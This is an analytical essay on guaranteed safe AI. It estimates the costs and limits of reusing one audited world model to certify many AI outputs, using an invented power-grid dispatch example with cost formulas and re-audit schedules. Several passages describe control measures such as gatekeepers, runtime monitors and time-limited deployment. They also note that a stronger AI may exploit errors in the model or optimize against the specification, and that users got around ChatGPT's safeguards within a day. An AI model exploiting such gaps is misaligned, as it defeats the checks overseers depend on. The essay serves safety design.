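# Reusing one world-model audit to certify many AI outputs: savings, limits and the cost of re-auditing

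## The claim that one audit can serve many AI outputs

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe using mathematical proof. People write a formal model of the part of the world that an AI can affect, and a formal statement of which effects they will accept. A computer program then checks the AI's outputs against both, and an output takes effect only if it passes. The name comes from the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

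Reusing an audit is appealing partly because it could save money. Skilled people need a long time to judge whether a formal model fits the real world, but once they have, a machine can check many outputs against the model, which spreads the cost of the judgement over all of them. It is less clear how far the cost spreads in practice, because the judgement holds only while the model, the world and the model's uses stay close to what the judges examined.

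### Proofs about a model

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of detailed testing, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Testers cannot try every input, and the inputs change once a system is in use. Older branches of engineering have done better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

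To get something similar for AI, they combine three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the part of the world that matters for safety. A safety specification states mathematically, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks whether an output meets the specification according to the model, by checking a certificate. The certificate is a proof that one output meets the specification under one version of the model, or a proven bound on the probability that it does. The AI itself, or a separate proof-searching program, has to find the certificate. Finding the proof can be very hard, while checking it takes only a few hundred lines of code, as in proof-carrying code, an older technique in which a program travels with a proof of its own safety. The system that contains these components is called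 a gatekeeper, and it lets an output take effect only if the output has a valid certificate.

What "relative to the model" means is easiest to see in a formula. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a sample specification that amounts to this:

$$P\Big(\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}_v\big(M(\text{AI acts})\big)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}_v\big(M(\text{AI does nothing})\big)\Big) < 10^{-4}$$

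Under this inequality, the chance that some person *v* is harmed if the AI acts, but would not have been harmed if it had done nothing, is below one in 10,000. The world model *M* appears twice because it generates both the future in which the AI acts and the future in which it does nothing. A certificate for the inequality is therefore a theorem about *M*. If *M* omits some way people can be harmed, the theorem remains true, but that harm can still occur.

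A proof can't close that gap, so people, perhaps with AI help, have to judge whether the model and the specification fit the real situation and the real intent. That judgement is the audit. In Dalrymple's plan, AI systems propose changes to the model, drawing on scientific papers, data and conversations with experts, and humans review every change. He calls the audited model a "root of trust". It is part of a larger trusted base, which includes everything that must be right for a certificate to mean what it appears to: the model, the specification, the checking program and the hardware it runs on. The trusted base doesn't include the AI that wrote the output or whatever searched for the proof.

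The amount of auditing that can be spread across outputs depends on the kind of world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 there is no model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned model that people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made scientific models. Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-written, that human domain experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law, and Level 5 uses no model, instead requiring the specification to hold in every possible world. The argument for spreading the cost of one audit over many outputs fits Level 3 best, because at lower levels nobody has read the whole model and at higher levels proof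 replaces much of the human auditing. Even Level 4 requires some judgement. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

An audited model need not be exact. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that it should be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least everything the real system can do, so that safety proved in the model holds in reality. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the temperature itself. The drawback is that such a model can cause safe outputs to be rejected. Ammann notes that her sketch of a test for whether a virus can enter human cells would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop that drafted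 the position paper, replied under her post that the feasibility of useful over-approximations like these is "risible" and that he would like to see a demonstration.

### A power grid as the running example

In this invented example, an AI proposes a dispatch plan for a regional power grid every five minutes, or 105,120 plans a year. Each plan sets how much each power station should generate and how much each battery should charge or discharge. The world model describes the lines, transformers and generators, and gives the range within which demand, wind and sunshine may move before the next plan. The specification requires that no line carry more than its rated current and that the grid survive the sudden loss of any one large generator. The gatekeeper checks the certificate that comes with each plan. If the certificate is missing or invalid, the grid falls back on a cautious plan from a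 simpler controller. Before the system starts running, a team of power engineers audits the model and the specification.

A power grid is a favorable example for the proposal. Dalrymple lists real-time power dispatch among the candidate applications, and Ammann, in her reply to critics, names electrical grids as a good fit because the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate. She excludes chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for safety to be specified formally. If the saving is small for a grid, it is unlikely to be large in messier domains.

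### The safety tax

A safety tax, or alignment tax, is what a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, divided it into worse performance, the money and effort of development, and delay before release. He argued that in a competitive market even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive, because customers can easily move to a rival that skipped the safety work.

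Dalrymple and colleagues argue that costly safety measures tempt developers to cut corners. A thorough suite of evaluations is expensive, and developers would presumably have to pay for it again with each new AI system. Some approaches to guaranteed safe AI, by contrast, "may allow for most of these costs to be amortised". Once the specifications exist, developers "could likely" check each new AI system "at a much lower marginal cost".

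The argument covers only some approaches and most of the costs, and the saving only "may" reduce the temptation. It also depends on satisfactory specifications and scalable verification methods already existing. The passage is about verifying new AI systems against existing specifications, and it mentions neither individual outputs nor the world model. Ammann's later summary goes further by including the world model, the component most exposed to changes in the world. In her version, costs amortise "given that a world model and safety spec can be reused across models", where "models" means AI models.

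Evaluations also allow some reuse, since teams carry over test suites and training pipelines, so the contrast with them is less sharp than it looks. Leike reports that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that by the time he wrote, a similar job took three because his team could reuse data and code. He expected this reuse to fail at some point, when the old techniques stop working on more capable models. The gatekeeper has an advantage here, since a certificate about a grid plan is equally good whichever AI produced the plan.

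Amortization also leaves part of the tax unreduced. In the grid example, the engineers' months of work and the delay before launch are one-time costs, so each plan's share shrinks as plans accumulate. But the gatekeeper also refuses some safe plans because the model is too cautious, and that loss of performance recurs for as long as the system runs. The cost of finding proofs recurs too. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, describes the gatekeeper's check as "a simple and cheap operation". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) supports this, reporting that the proof checker Lean typically re-checks one of the paper's certificates in under 100 milliseconds. At that speed, checking a year of grid plans would take less than three hours if their certificates were equally simple. The same paper puts the cost of producing an output with assurance at up to 5 to 20 times that of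 an ordinary output in the heaviest configurations, though this is a rough bound and not a measurement.

Another way to reduce the safety tax is to apply it to fewer actions. Gooen (2026), in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, points out that a hundredfold overhead on 0.1% of actions adds only about 10% to the total. This works where developers can tell the dangerous actions from the rest. It is less suited to a large audit, though, because when fewer outputs go through the gatekeeper, each carries a larger share of the audit's overhead. It hardly helps for the grid, as any of the 105,120 plans could overload a line.

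### Three kinds of reuse

One audit may serve many outputs of the same AI, as when the engineers approve the grid model in January and the gatekeeper relies on it for every plan until December. It may serve several AI systems, if the operator replaces the planning AI with a newer one or lets rival companies submit plans. It may also serve several deployments, if a second grid operator adopts a model that the first operator's engineers approved. The arguments for these three kinds of reuse differ considerably in strength.

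The 2024 paper describes reuse across AI systems, and the architecture supports it well because the AI is outside the trusted base. But a stronger AI searches harder. If an error in the grid model makes some odd combination of battery settings look safe and profitable, a weak planner may never find that combination, while a strong one may choose it regularly. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about specifications, which may need to be highly accurate when a strong AI optimizes against them. An audit that was thorough enough for one generation of planners may therefore not be thorough enough for the next.

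The case for reuse is weakest across deployments. A second power grid has different lines and generators, so its engineers can borrow component models and tools but must still judge whether the assembled model fits their network. Ammann more or less accepts this when she writes that each application may be narrow and that generality comes from the workflow that produces many of them. Reusing that workflow saves effort, but each new model still has to be audited. Ownership also affects reuse, because Dalrymple's plan keeps the shared tools open but lets companies treat the domain-specific models they build as proprietary.

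That leaves reuse across the outputs of one AI. If verifiers could certify a whole AI system before release, a single certificate would cover everything it later did. For today's large models both Ammann and Omohundro regard that as impractical, which is why each output needs its own certificate and why the number of outputs per audit matters so much. The strongest form of the claim is that the number is unlimited. It needs the most support, and a footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows why. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system with a proof of safety over *n* steps is then safe in the real world with probability at least

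$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If ε is one in a million, which would be an excellent audit, the bound is about 90% after a year of grid plans (*n* = 105,120) and about 35% after ten years. It approaches zero as *n* grows. The bound is a lower limit, and the true figure may be higher because many model errors do no harm. But the guarantee weakens with every reuse, even if ε stays constant, as the formula assumes.

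The proposal limits reuse. It suggests deploying a system for a fixed period, after which the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. It also calls for runtime monitors, programs that compare observations with the model during operation and trigger a fallback when the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but finds its inclusion telling, because he says it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That seems too quick, since a guarantee relative to a model is still worth having if monitors check the model against observations. The cost of monitoring should, however, be included in the price of the guarantee.

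### ARIA's change of course

ARIA set out to build all this. In 2024 Dalrymple planned to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. One strand of the programme would make the tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would apply the results in industry.

In November 2025 the agency dropped the training strand. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the skills he had planned to fund would probably emerge by default. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, the programme's new director, moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for formal modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first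 application. She also cited a political reason, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme that was going to test the gatekeeper now has other priorities, though the gatekeeper had not failed a test. Energy dispatch is still on the list of possible applications.

As proof search scales up, Ammann writes in the new thesis, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must audit carefully. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the human audit becomes a larger share of the remaining work, so reusing it matters more. She also hopes to make the audit easier, with tools that bring edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions to the auditors' attention. If those tools worked very well, reuse would matter less, because people could audit again whenever something changed.

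### Revision, drift and assumptions that belong to one output

One of three things that can reduce the saving is revision, a deliberate change to the world model or the specification. For example, engineers edit the model when the grid operator builds a new line or a regulator tightens a limit. Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date, for instance with new rooftop solar panels, as a separate application, which suggests that the work is steady. A revision can require three kinds of work: running the checker again on old certificates (re-checking), finding new proofs where the old ones fail (re-proving) and judging the changed model again (re-auditing). Grid plans expire after five minutes, so old certificates don't need re-checking or re-proving, and re-auditing is nearly all of the work. For software that stays in use for years, all three apply.

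Drift is a change in the world that makes an unchanged model less accurate. For example, as households buy electric cars, evening electricity demand can rise beyond the range that the engineers approved. That range of conditions is the model's domain of validity, and outside it a certificate can be formally correct but give no assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that such shifts will occur, partly because powerful AI itself creates new situations. Battery owners who learn how the planning AI behaves will start to trade against it, creating conditions that the auditors never saw.

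An output-specific assumption is a premise that a particular certificate needs but the shared audit did not cover. The plan for 14:05, for example, depends on sensor readings of which lines are in service at that time, and a sensor may be faulty. If an operator types a request to protect the hospital's supply during repairs, a person or program has to translate it into logic, and that translation may be wrong. Ammann's partial answer is that a model that allows for a range of starting states does not need exact data about any of them. That moves some of the premise into the audited model, so the work of checking it can be shared across many outputs. Something must still establish, 105,120 times a year, that the real state lies inside the range.

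## The arithmetic of spreading an audit's cost

Each output that passes through a gatekeeper has its own cost plus a share of the costs common to all outputs, and spreading those common costs over more outputs reduces only that share.

Each output has its own computing cost, *m*, for finding and checking a proof. Some outputs also need human review because their certificates rest on output-specific assumptions, such as the translation of an operator's typed request into logic. If a fraction *a* of outputs need review and each review costs *h*, review adds *a·h* to the average cost per output.

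The common cost begins with the audit. It costs *A*, and the audited model serves for *Y* years before the operator replaces it, so each year bears *A/Y*. Revisions come on top. If engineers revise the model *r* times a year, and after each revision the auditors must repeat a fraction *f* of the original audit, revisions add *r·f·A* a year. With *n* outputs a year,

$$\text{average cost per output} = m + a\,h + \frac{A/Y + r\,f\,A}{n}$$

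Of these quantities, *f* is probably the hardest to guess. Adding a power line is a small edit to a grid model, but it changes the current on nearby lines, so engineers may have to recheck a region much larger than the edit.

Some invented figures for the power grid show how the terms compare. Suppose the audit costs £2 million and the model lasts four years. Engineers revise it every quarter, and each revision repeats a quarter of the audit. Computing costs 50p per plan, and one plan in a hundred needs a £200 review. The first audit then costs £500,000 a year and the revisions cost £2 million a year. Spread over 105,120 plans a year, that comes to £23.78 per plan. Computing and reviews add an average of £2.50, for a total of £26.28. Without revisions, the total would be £7.26.

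| Case | First audit | Revisions | Human review | Computing | Total per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid example | £4.76 | £19.03 | £2.00 | £0.50 | £26.28 |
| No revisions | £4.76 | £0 | £2.00 | £0.50 | £7.26 |
| Each revision repeats the whole audit | £4.76 | £76.10 | £2.00 | £0.50 | £83.36 |
| One plan in ten needs review | £4.76 | £19.03 | £20.00 | £0.50 | £44.28 |
| One plan an hour (8,760 a year) | £57.08 | £228.31 | £2.00 | £0.50 | £287.89 |
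| Ten times as many plans | £0.48 | £1.90 | £2.00 | £0.50 | £4.88 |

(Rounding makes some rows differ from their totals by a penny.)

### Which term dominates

In the grid example, the operator spends £2 million on the first audit and £8 million on repeating parts of it over four years. Repeat audits cost more than the first whenever *r·f·Y* is greater than 1, and here it is 4. Even one revision a year, repeating a quarter of the audit, would cost as much as the first audit over the model's life. The amortization argument is about the cost of the first audit, which is only a fifth of the total audit cost here.

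Keeping the model in service for eight years instead of four would save £2.38 a plan, while halving *f* would save £9.51. It is therefore better for an operator to build a model whose parts engineers can change and re-audit separately than one that lasts a long time.

Higher volume lowers the shared cost per plan, but each plan also has £2.50 of its own costs, four-fifths of which is human review. The shared cost per plan falls to the same £2.50 at a million plans a year, and above that volume the plan's own costs are the larger part. At ten times the grid's present volume, the total is £4.88 a plan. Halving the cost of a review saves about £105,000 a year at present volume and ten times as much at ten times the volume. There is a similar pattern in science. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an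 argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it must reconstruct it, so saving each reader a little work adds up.

Sharing a model more widely saves much less if each new user also brings new changes. If the operator issues plans every 30 seconds instead of every five minutes, *n* rises tenfold and nothing else has to change. If ten regions share one model instead, each region adds its own lines and limits. If that means 40 revisions a year instead of four, each still repeating a quarter of the audit, the revision cost per plan stays at £19.03 and the total falls only to £22.00.

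The formula leaves out the cost of safe plans that the gatekeeper refuses. If it refuses one safe plan in a hundred and the cautious fallback costs £500 more to run, the average cost per plan rises by £5 at any volume, which is twice the combined cost of computing and human review.

### How often to audit again

The formula includes only deliberate changes, so the operator has to choose separately when to check for drift.

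Reliability engineers face the same problem with equipment that fails silently, such as a backup generator whose failure is discovered only during a power cut. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* models this with a fixed cost for each check and a loss that accumulates from the moment of failure until the next check. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks.

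For a world model, let a re-audit cost *R*, let faults arise at a rate of *λ* a year, and let an unnoticed fault cost *L* a year. Re-auditing every *T* years costs *R/T* a year. Each fault lasts *T/2* years on average before the auditors find it, so the expected loss is *λLT/2* a year. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and raise the second, and the sum is lowest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

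$$-\frac{R}{T^2}+\frac{\lambda L}{2}=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\sqrt{\frac{2R}{\lambda L}}$$

The result is an approximation that holds when *λT* is small, meaning that a fault is unlikely to arise in any one interval.

Suppose a re-audit of the grid model costs £500,000, a fault arises once in ten years on average (*λ* = 0.1), and an unnoticed fault costs £20 million a year, equivalent to a 2% yearly chance of a £1 billion blackout. Then the re-audit interval *T* is 0.71 years, or about 8.5 months (8.7 months without the approximation). On this schedule the operator spends about £707,000 a year on re-audits and expects to lose the same amount to unnoticed faults. Together that is £13.45 a plan, about half of the £26.28.

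Some of this may overlap with the cost of revisions, since the engineers already re-audit part of the model every quarter. But a re-audit after a revision covers what the engineers changed, whereas drift affects the parts they left alone. To detect drift as well, the quarterly re-audit would have to compare the unedited parts with the real grid.

Nobody knows *λ* with any precision, but the answer is not very sensitive to it. Waiting twice as long as the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, so an estimate of *λ* that is wrong by a factor of four does modest harm. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* compares simple approximations because finding the exact optimum takes a numerical search and knowledge of how failures are distributed over time. If failures become more likely with age, the best schedule puts checks closer and closer together, as *Maintenance Theory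 of Reliability* shows for one class of distributions. A re-audit that brings the model up to date should reset its age, which makes equal intervals reasonable again.

A larger problem is that auditors miss faults. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* derives exact schedules for tests that can fail to find a fault, and a rough version for the grid is easy to work out. If each re-audit catches only half the faults present, a fault survives one extra interval on average, so it lasts 1.5*T* instead of 0.5*T*. The best interval then shrinks to 4.9 months, and the yearly cost rises from £1.41 million to £2.45 million. Even that figure assumes that every re-audit is a fresh chance to find the fault, but repeating the audit won't help if the auditors cannot recognize that kind of fault at all.

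Runtime monitors have the opposite effect. If a monitor caught nine in ten faults as soon as they arose, the best interval would lengthen to about 2.2 years and the yearly cost would fall to about £447,000. The operator would save money overall if the monitor cost less than about £967,000 a year.

Drift also reduces the savings from volume. When ten regions share a model, an unnoticed fault harms all ten, so *L* rises tenfold and the best interval between audits falls from 8.5 months to 2.7. The drift cost per plan falls only with the square root of volume, so ten times the outputs cut it to about a third, from £13.45 to £4.25.

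### The same fault in every output

When a person checks each output separately, the mistakes are at least partly independent, but a mistake in a shared model affects every certificate that relies on it. How much to spend on the audit should therefore depend on how many outputs will use it.

Suppose that with no audit the model contains a serious fault with probability *p₀*, and that spending *x* on the audit reduces the probability to

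$$p_0\,e^{-x/k},$$

where *k* is the spending that removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. If the fault is there, each of *N* outputs loses *ℓ*. The operator wants to minimize the cost of the audit plus the expected loss:

$$x + p_0\,e^{-x/k}\,N\ell \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^*=k\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,N\,\ell}{k}\right)$$

The best amount to spend on an audit grows slowly, with the logarithm of *N*. For the grid, take *p₀* = 0.5, *k* = £400,000 and four years of plans (*N* = 420,480). A loss of £190 a plan matches the £20 million a year above. The best audit then costs about £1.84 million, close to the assumed £2 million. With ten times as many plans and the same loss on each, it costs £2.76 million, or 50% more. The expected loss from remaining faults is £400,000 in both cases, because the larger audit reduces the fault probability from 0.5% to 0.05%. The combined cost per plan of the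 audit and the remaining risk falls from £5.33 to 75p. On these assumptions, amortization works well even after the operator pays for a better audit.

If each plan had its own independent 0.5% chance of being faulty, the operator would see about 2,100 bad plans in four years and lose about £400,000, fairly predictably. If all the plans shared one possible fault, there would be a 99.5% chance of no loss and a 0.5% chance of losing £80 million. The expected loss is the same, but a small company could survive the first case and not the second. The real-world safety bound of Dalrymple and colleagues allows for a new chance of error at every step, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

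A fault could run through all 420,480 plans because many faults cause no visible loss for a long time. Somebody would notice if every plan lost money, but if the model contains the wrong rating for a type of cable, nothing happens until a hot evening when demand is high and the cable is near its true limit.

The exponential is a more doubtful assumption. It implies that each extra £277,000 halves the remaining risk, however much the operator has already spent, so the tenth team of auditors cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion as the first. Engineers make a similar assumption about redundant parts. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, two components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n* have a combined rate of at most 1/*n*², provided that the failures are independent. Teams of power engineers who trained on the same textbooks and use the same software do not fail independently.

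*VStress* (2026) examines this problem for automated checks on AI answers. The researchers corrupted the checks in controlled ways and measured how far the checkers' errors depended on one another. That dependence predicted how much a new checker would add. A further check is useful only when it adds information the earlier ones lacked, so their method decides for each item whether another check is worth running, and it used an average of 3.4 checks per item. The checkers were software, not human auditors, but it would be surprising if people with a common background did better.

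The result changes if some faults are impossible to find at any price. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the grid model contains one. This adds an expected loss of £1.90 a plan, raising the floor from £2.50 to £4.40. The added loss comes to £800,000 over four years, or £8 million with ten times as many plans, which is nearly three times the cost of the best audit. Expected loss then grows in proportion to *N*, while audit spending grows with the logarithm of *N*. An operator in that position would do better to spend money on monitors, or on a second model built by people who work differently, than on a longer audit.

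### What reuse has cost in software

Software developers have long faced a similar choice, between writing a component for one product and spending more to write one that many products can use. Frakes and Terry (1996), in *Software Reuse*, review the models that economists of software built for it. In one by Gaffney and Durek, when a product consists entirely of reused code, its cost relative to new code is

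$$C = b + \frac{E}{n}$$

Here *E* is the cost of writing the reusable version relative to an ordinary one, *n* is the number of uses, and *b* is the relative cost of fitting it into each product. This formula has the same form as the audit formula, with *b* in place of *m + a·h* and no term for revisions.

The best-known values come from IBM. *The Business Case for Software Reuse* (Poulin, Caruso and Hancock, 1993) puts *E* at 1.5 and *b* at 0.2. With those values, reusing a component costs less than writing new code each time from the second use onward, and over ten uses it costs 35% as much. Slides from a July 2024 symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) still include both quantities in a cost model for product families. That model builds on another that its developers calibrated to 161 projects.

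The number of uses needed to break even depends heavily on *b*. Gaffney and Durek estimate *b* at 0.85 when developers reuse only the source code and must repeat the requirements, design and testing, and at 0.08 when they reuse everything except the testing. At IBM's *E* of 1.5, a component needs ten uses to break even in the first case and two in the second. Reuse saves the most when it includes the thinking behind the code, and that kind of work makes up most of an audit.

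More complex components need more uses to recover their cost. In a study by Favaro that Frakes and Terry report, simple data structures recovered their costs after two uses, a graph component needed about five, and the most complex component needed 13. A world model of a power grid is far more complex than any of these, and its one-time cost is also much larger relative to the cost of a single use. A reusable component costs perhaps one and a half times as much as an ordinary one, but a £2 million audit costs 10,000 times as much as one £200 review, so it takes thousands of uses to repay.

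There is less evidence for these figures than the formulas suggest. Frakes and Terry say that none of the cost models they review were derived from data or validated with it. Mohagheghi and Conradi (2007), in *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse*, found eleven industrial studies to review and called the evidence sparse.

Krüger and Berger (2020) later made better measurements in *An Empirical Analysis of the Costs of Clone- and Platform-Oriented Software Reuse*, combining 26 interviews at Axis, a maker of network cameras, with 57 publications. They compared copying and adapting an existing system with building every product from one shared platform. Writing features for a platform cost about 20% more, while developing each product from it cost about 67% less. The median overall saving was 52%. The ranges were wide, and many of the publications were companies' accounts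 of their own projects, which companies are more likely to publish when a project went well.

Their finding about changes corresponds most closely to the revision term. At Axis, passing on a fix cost more with a shared platform, although most researchers had assumed it would cost less because developers make the fix only once. One reason was that changes in a platform affect features that depend on one another. Another was that the teams with long-lived copies often didn't pass on fixes at all, so part of the platform's extra cost was work that the other teams skipped. The same comparison could mislead a grid operator, because separate regional models would look cheaper to maintain if nobody carried corrections from one to the next.

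Two further studies suggest that savings are not automatic. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), a survey of people who build autonomous systems, 63% of 30 respondents said reuse had raised productivity, but only 37% said it had lowered costs, and 23% said it had lowered quality. *Large scale reuse of microservices using DevOps and InnerSource practices* (2023) reports that developers of shared services at the telecoms company Ericsson said using a shared service brings costs of its own.

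### When conventional checks are enough

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a world model is worth building only where conventional checks of the output don't suffice. Engineers can already analyze software for particular flaws, or calculate whether a bridge design will stand, without a new model. To add anything, the model would have to predict what those tools cannot, and the critics doubt that anyone can build such a model and keep it simple enough to audit. A commenter on the forum post announcing the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues adds that cautious assumptions don't remove the difficulty, because even a conservative model used to judge code must distinguish an attack on an unknown flaw from harmless code, and most of the work is making predictions that good.

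A world model is worth having if its average cost per output, plus the expected loss from what it misses, is lower than the same sum for the conventional check.

If the conventional check is an engineer who reviews every plan for £200, the world model is cheaper above about 12,700 plans a year, or 35 a day, even when it catches no more errors than the engineer. The grid issues eight times that many. If the conventional check is instead an automatic simulation that tests each plan against a list of likely failures for £1, the world model is more expensive at any volume, because it costs at least £2.50 a plan. At present volume the extra cost is about £2.66 million a year, which the world model can recover only by preventing losses that the simulation would let through. Averting one £50 million blackout every 19 years would be enough.

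That is possible, because a simulation tests a finite list of cases, whereas a proof covers every case in the model's range. The comparison also somewhat overstates the extra cost of the world model, because the simulation needs a model of the network too, and the operator already pays to keep that one up to date. If half of the revision cost would arise anyway, the world model has to prevent only £1.66 million of losses a year.

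*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related distinction between tasks where verifying the result costs a person less than the result is worth and tasks where it costs more. It suggests that tamper-evident logs and digital signatures could move some tasks into the first group. For the grid, they might reduce the cost of reviewing a plan's own assumptions, such as which sensor readings it relied on, although a signed reading from a faulty sensor is still wrong.

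Defenders of the approach reply that a model can leave out whatever the specification doesn't mention. Proving that an AI never communicates outside an approved channel requires a model of the computer and its connections, and very little else. In the formula, dividing *A* by ten has the same effect as multiplying *n* by ten, so a model that costs £200,000 to audit would bring the grid's cost down to £4.88 a plan without any increase in the number of plans. But the simpler the model, the more likely a conventional tool can already check the property.

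The defenders' case is better where no cheap check exists. One of their examples is a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. Nobody has such a model. Suppose auditing one cost £100 million, the model stayed in use for ten years, and each yearly revision required repeating a tenth of the audit. With 10,000 candidate chemicals a year, each would carry £2,000 of the shared cost, which is probably small compared with the cost of the laboratory work it might replace. But a mistake in the model of the liver would affect the certificate of every chemical that the liver breaks down.

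## Which certificates survive a change to the model

The cost of a revision depends partly on how many existing certificates it invalidates, and that follows from what a certificate proves. Take one dispatch plan *u* for the grid. Let *M(s, u)* be the set of all futures that the world model allows if the plan takes effect while the grid is in state *s*. Let *S* be the set of futures that the specification accepts, and let *E* be the set of starting states that this certificate covers. The certificate proves that

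$$\text{for every } s \in E:\quad M(s,u)\subseteq S$$

Every future that the model allows is acceptable, whichever covered state the grid starts in. *M* gives a set because Dalrymple and colleagues define a world model as returning, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next. When the specification limits a probability, the limit must hold for every distribution in the set.

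For the real grid to be safe, what actually happens must also be among the futures in *M*, people must find the futures in *S* acceptable, and the grid must be in one of the states in *E*. Engineers can judge *M* and *S* once for all plans in the shared audit, but they cannot know in January whether the grid will be in one of the states in *E* at 14:05 on 3 June.

In practice, *E* stands for all of a plan's output-specific assumptions, including preconditions, such as a repair crew having left a line before the plan switches it on. A translated request strictly adds a clause to the specification, but the clause applies to only one plan, so no shared audit has covered it. Another premise is that the proof is about this system and not a similar one. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to its system, but the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* still lists this as an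 open problem when certificates pass between organisations.

Certificate writers have some choice about where to put a premise. In an example about translating programs between languages, Dalrymple and colleagues put the constraints on a program's inputs into the world model, where auditors would see them once. A premise that can't go there should at least be visible. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) describes a framework in which AI agents helped to prove 35 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its table of benchmark proofs marks each theorem that has side conditions. A grid operator could use similar marks to choose which plans a person should review.

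### Ranges instead of exact data

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, thinks the approach fails at *E*. He argues that even with a perfect model, a prover would need detailed and complete data about the initial conditions, which nobody can collect for most of the threats that worry people. One of his examples is the effect of a new virus on the human body. A recent map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

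Ammann's reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is that a non-deterministic model, which lists what may happen without choosing among the possibilities, can work from bounds. ARIA's original plan, the *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), builds this into the guarantee it aims for:

$$\text{for every } C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe}\mid C)\le p$$

Here *I* is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions, and the system may be deployed only if the risk stays below *p* for all of them.

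The reply works well for quantities that engineers measure on a scale. Suppose that regional demand always lies between 3,000 and 5,000 megawatts (MW), and that a plan sends 18% of demand through a line rated at 1,000 MW. The line then carries at most 900 MW, and the certificate doesn't depend on how much any particular household uses. Its premise is now a range instead of an exact figure, and the auditors can judge once whether the range is wide enough.

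Making a certificate cover a range of possibilities works less well for facts that are either true or false. If the region has 200 lines and the certificate had to cover every combination of lines in and out of service, no plan would pass, because one of those combinations is a total blackout. A workable compromise is to assume that the control room's list of lines in service is wrong about at most one line, which gives 201 cases. Allowing up to two errors gives 20,101. The certificate still depends on the list being nearly correct.

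A range of error is also useful only if the sensor works. An engineer can allow for a meter that reads 2% high, but no useful range covers a meter that a hacker controls. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, accept that an attacker might alter the video from a single camera. They propose comparing several sensors with one another, and they list a formal theory of how far to trust such readings as an unsolved problem.

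Mistranslation is the part of *E* that ranges in the world model do not address, because the uncertainty is about what the operator wanted, not about the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several specifications, so the gatekeeper could require a plan to satisfy every plausible reading of "protect the hospital's supply", which helps if the right reading is among them.

Widening a range can also make the gatekeeper refuse a plan it would otherwise accept. If the engineers widened the demand range to 6,000 MW to be safe, the same plan could put 1,080 MW on the line, and the gatekeeper would refuse it. Engineers can keep ranges narrow by looking only a short way ahead. Ammann describes a design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which a certificate has to show only that a cautious backup controller could still recover the system after the next step or two. For the grid, the range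 would have to cover ten minutes of changing demand instead of a whole day.

Someone must also justify the bounds. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, whose designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but she notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error. The example is stronger evidence that a simplified model can be useful than that people can find simplifications guaranteed to be cautious.

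Dickson's objection therefore remains strong for a virus in a body but is much weaker for a grid. Even for a grid, someone must check for each plan that the readings are sound, that the line list is nearly right, and that the translation matches what the request means.

### Narrower and wider models

The five-minute plans expire too soon for old certificates to matter, so suppose the operator also keeps 1,000 standing plans for emergencies, each certified and meant to last a year. In the spring, the engineers revise the model.

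If the revised model *M′* allows fewer futures than *M*, all the certificates survive. Anything that *M′* allows, *M* also allowed, and the old proof showed that everything *M* allowed was acceptable:

$$M'(s,u)\subseteq M(s,u)\subseteq S$$

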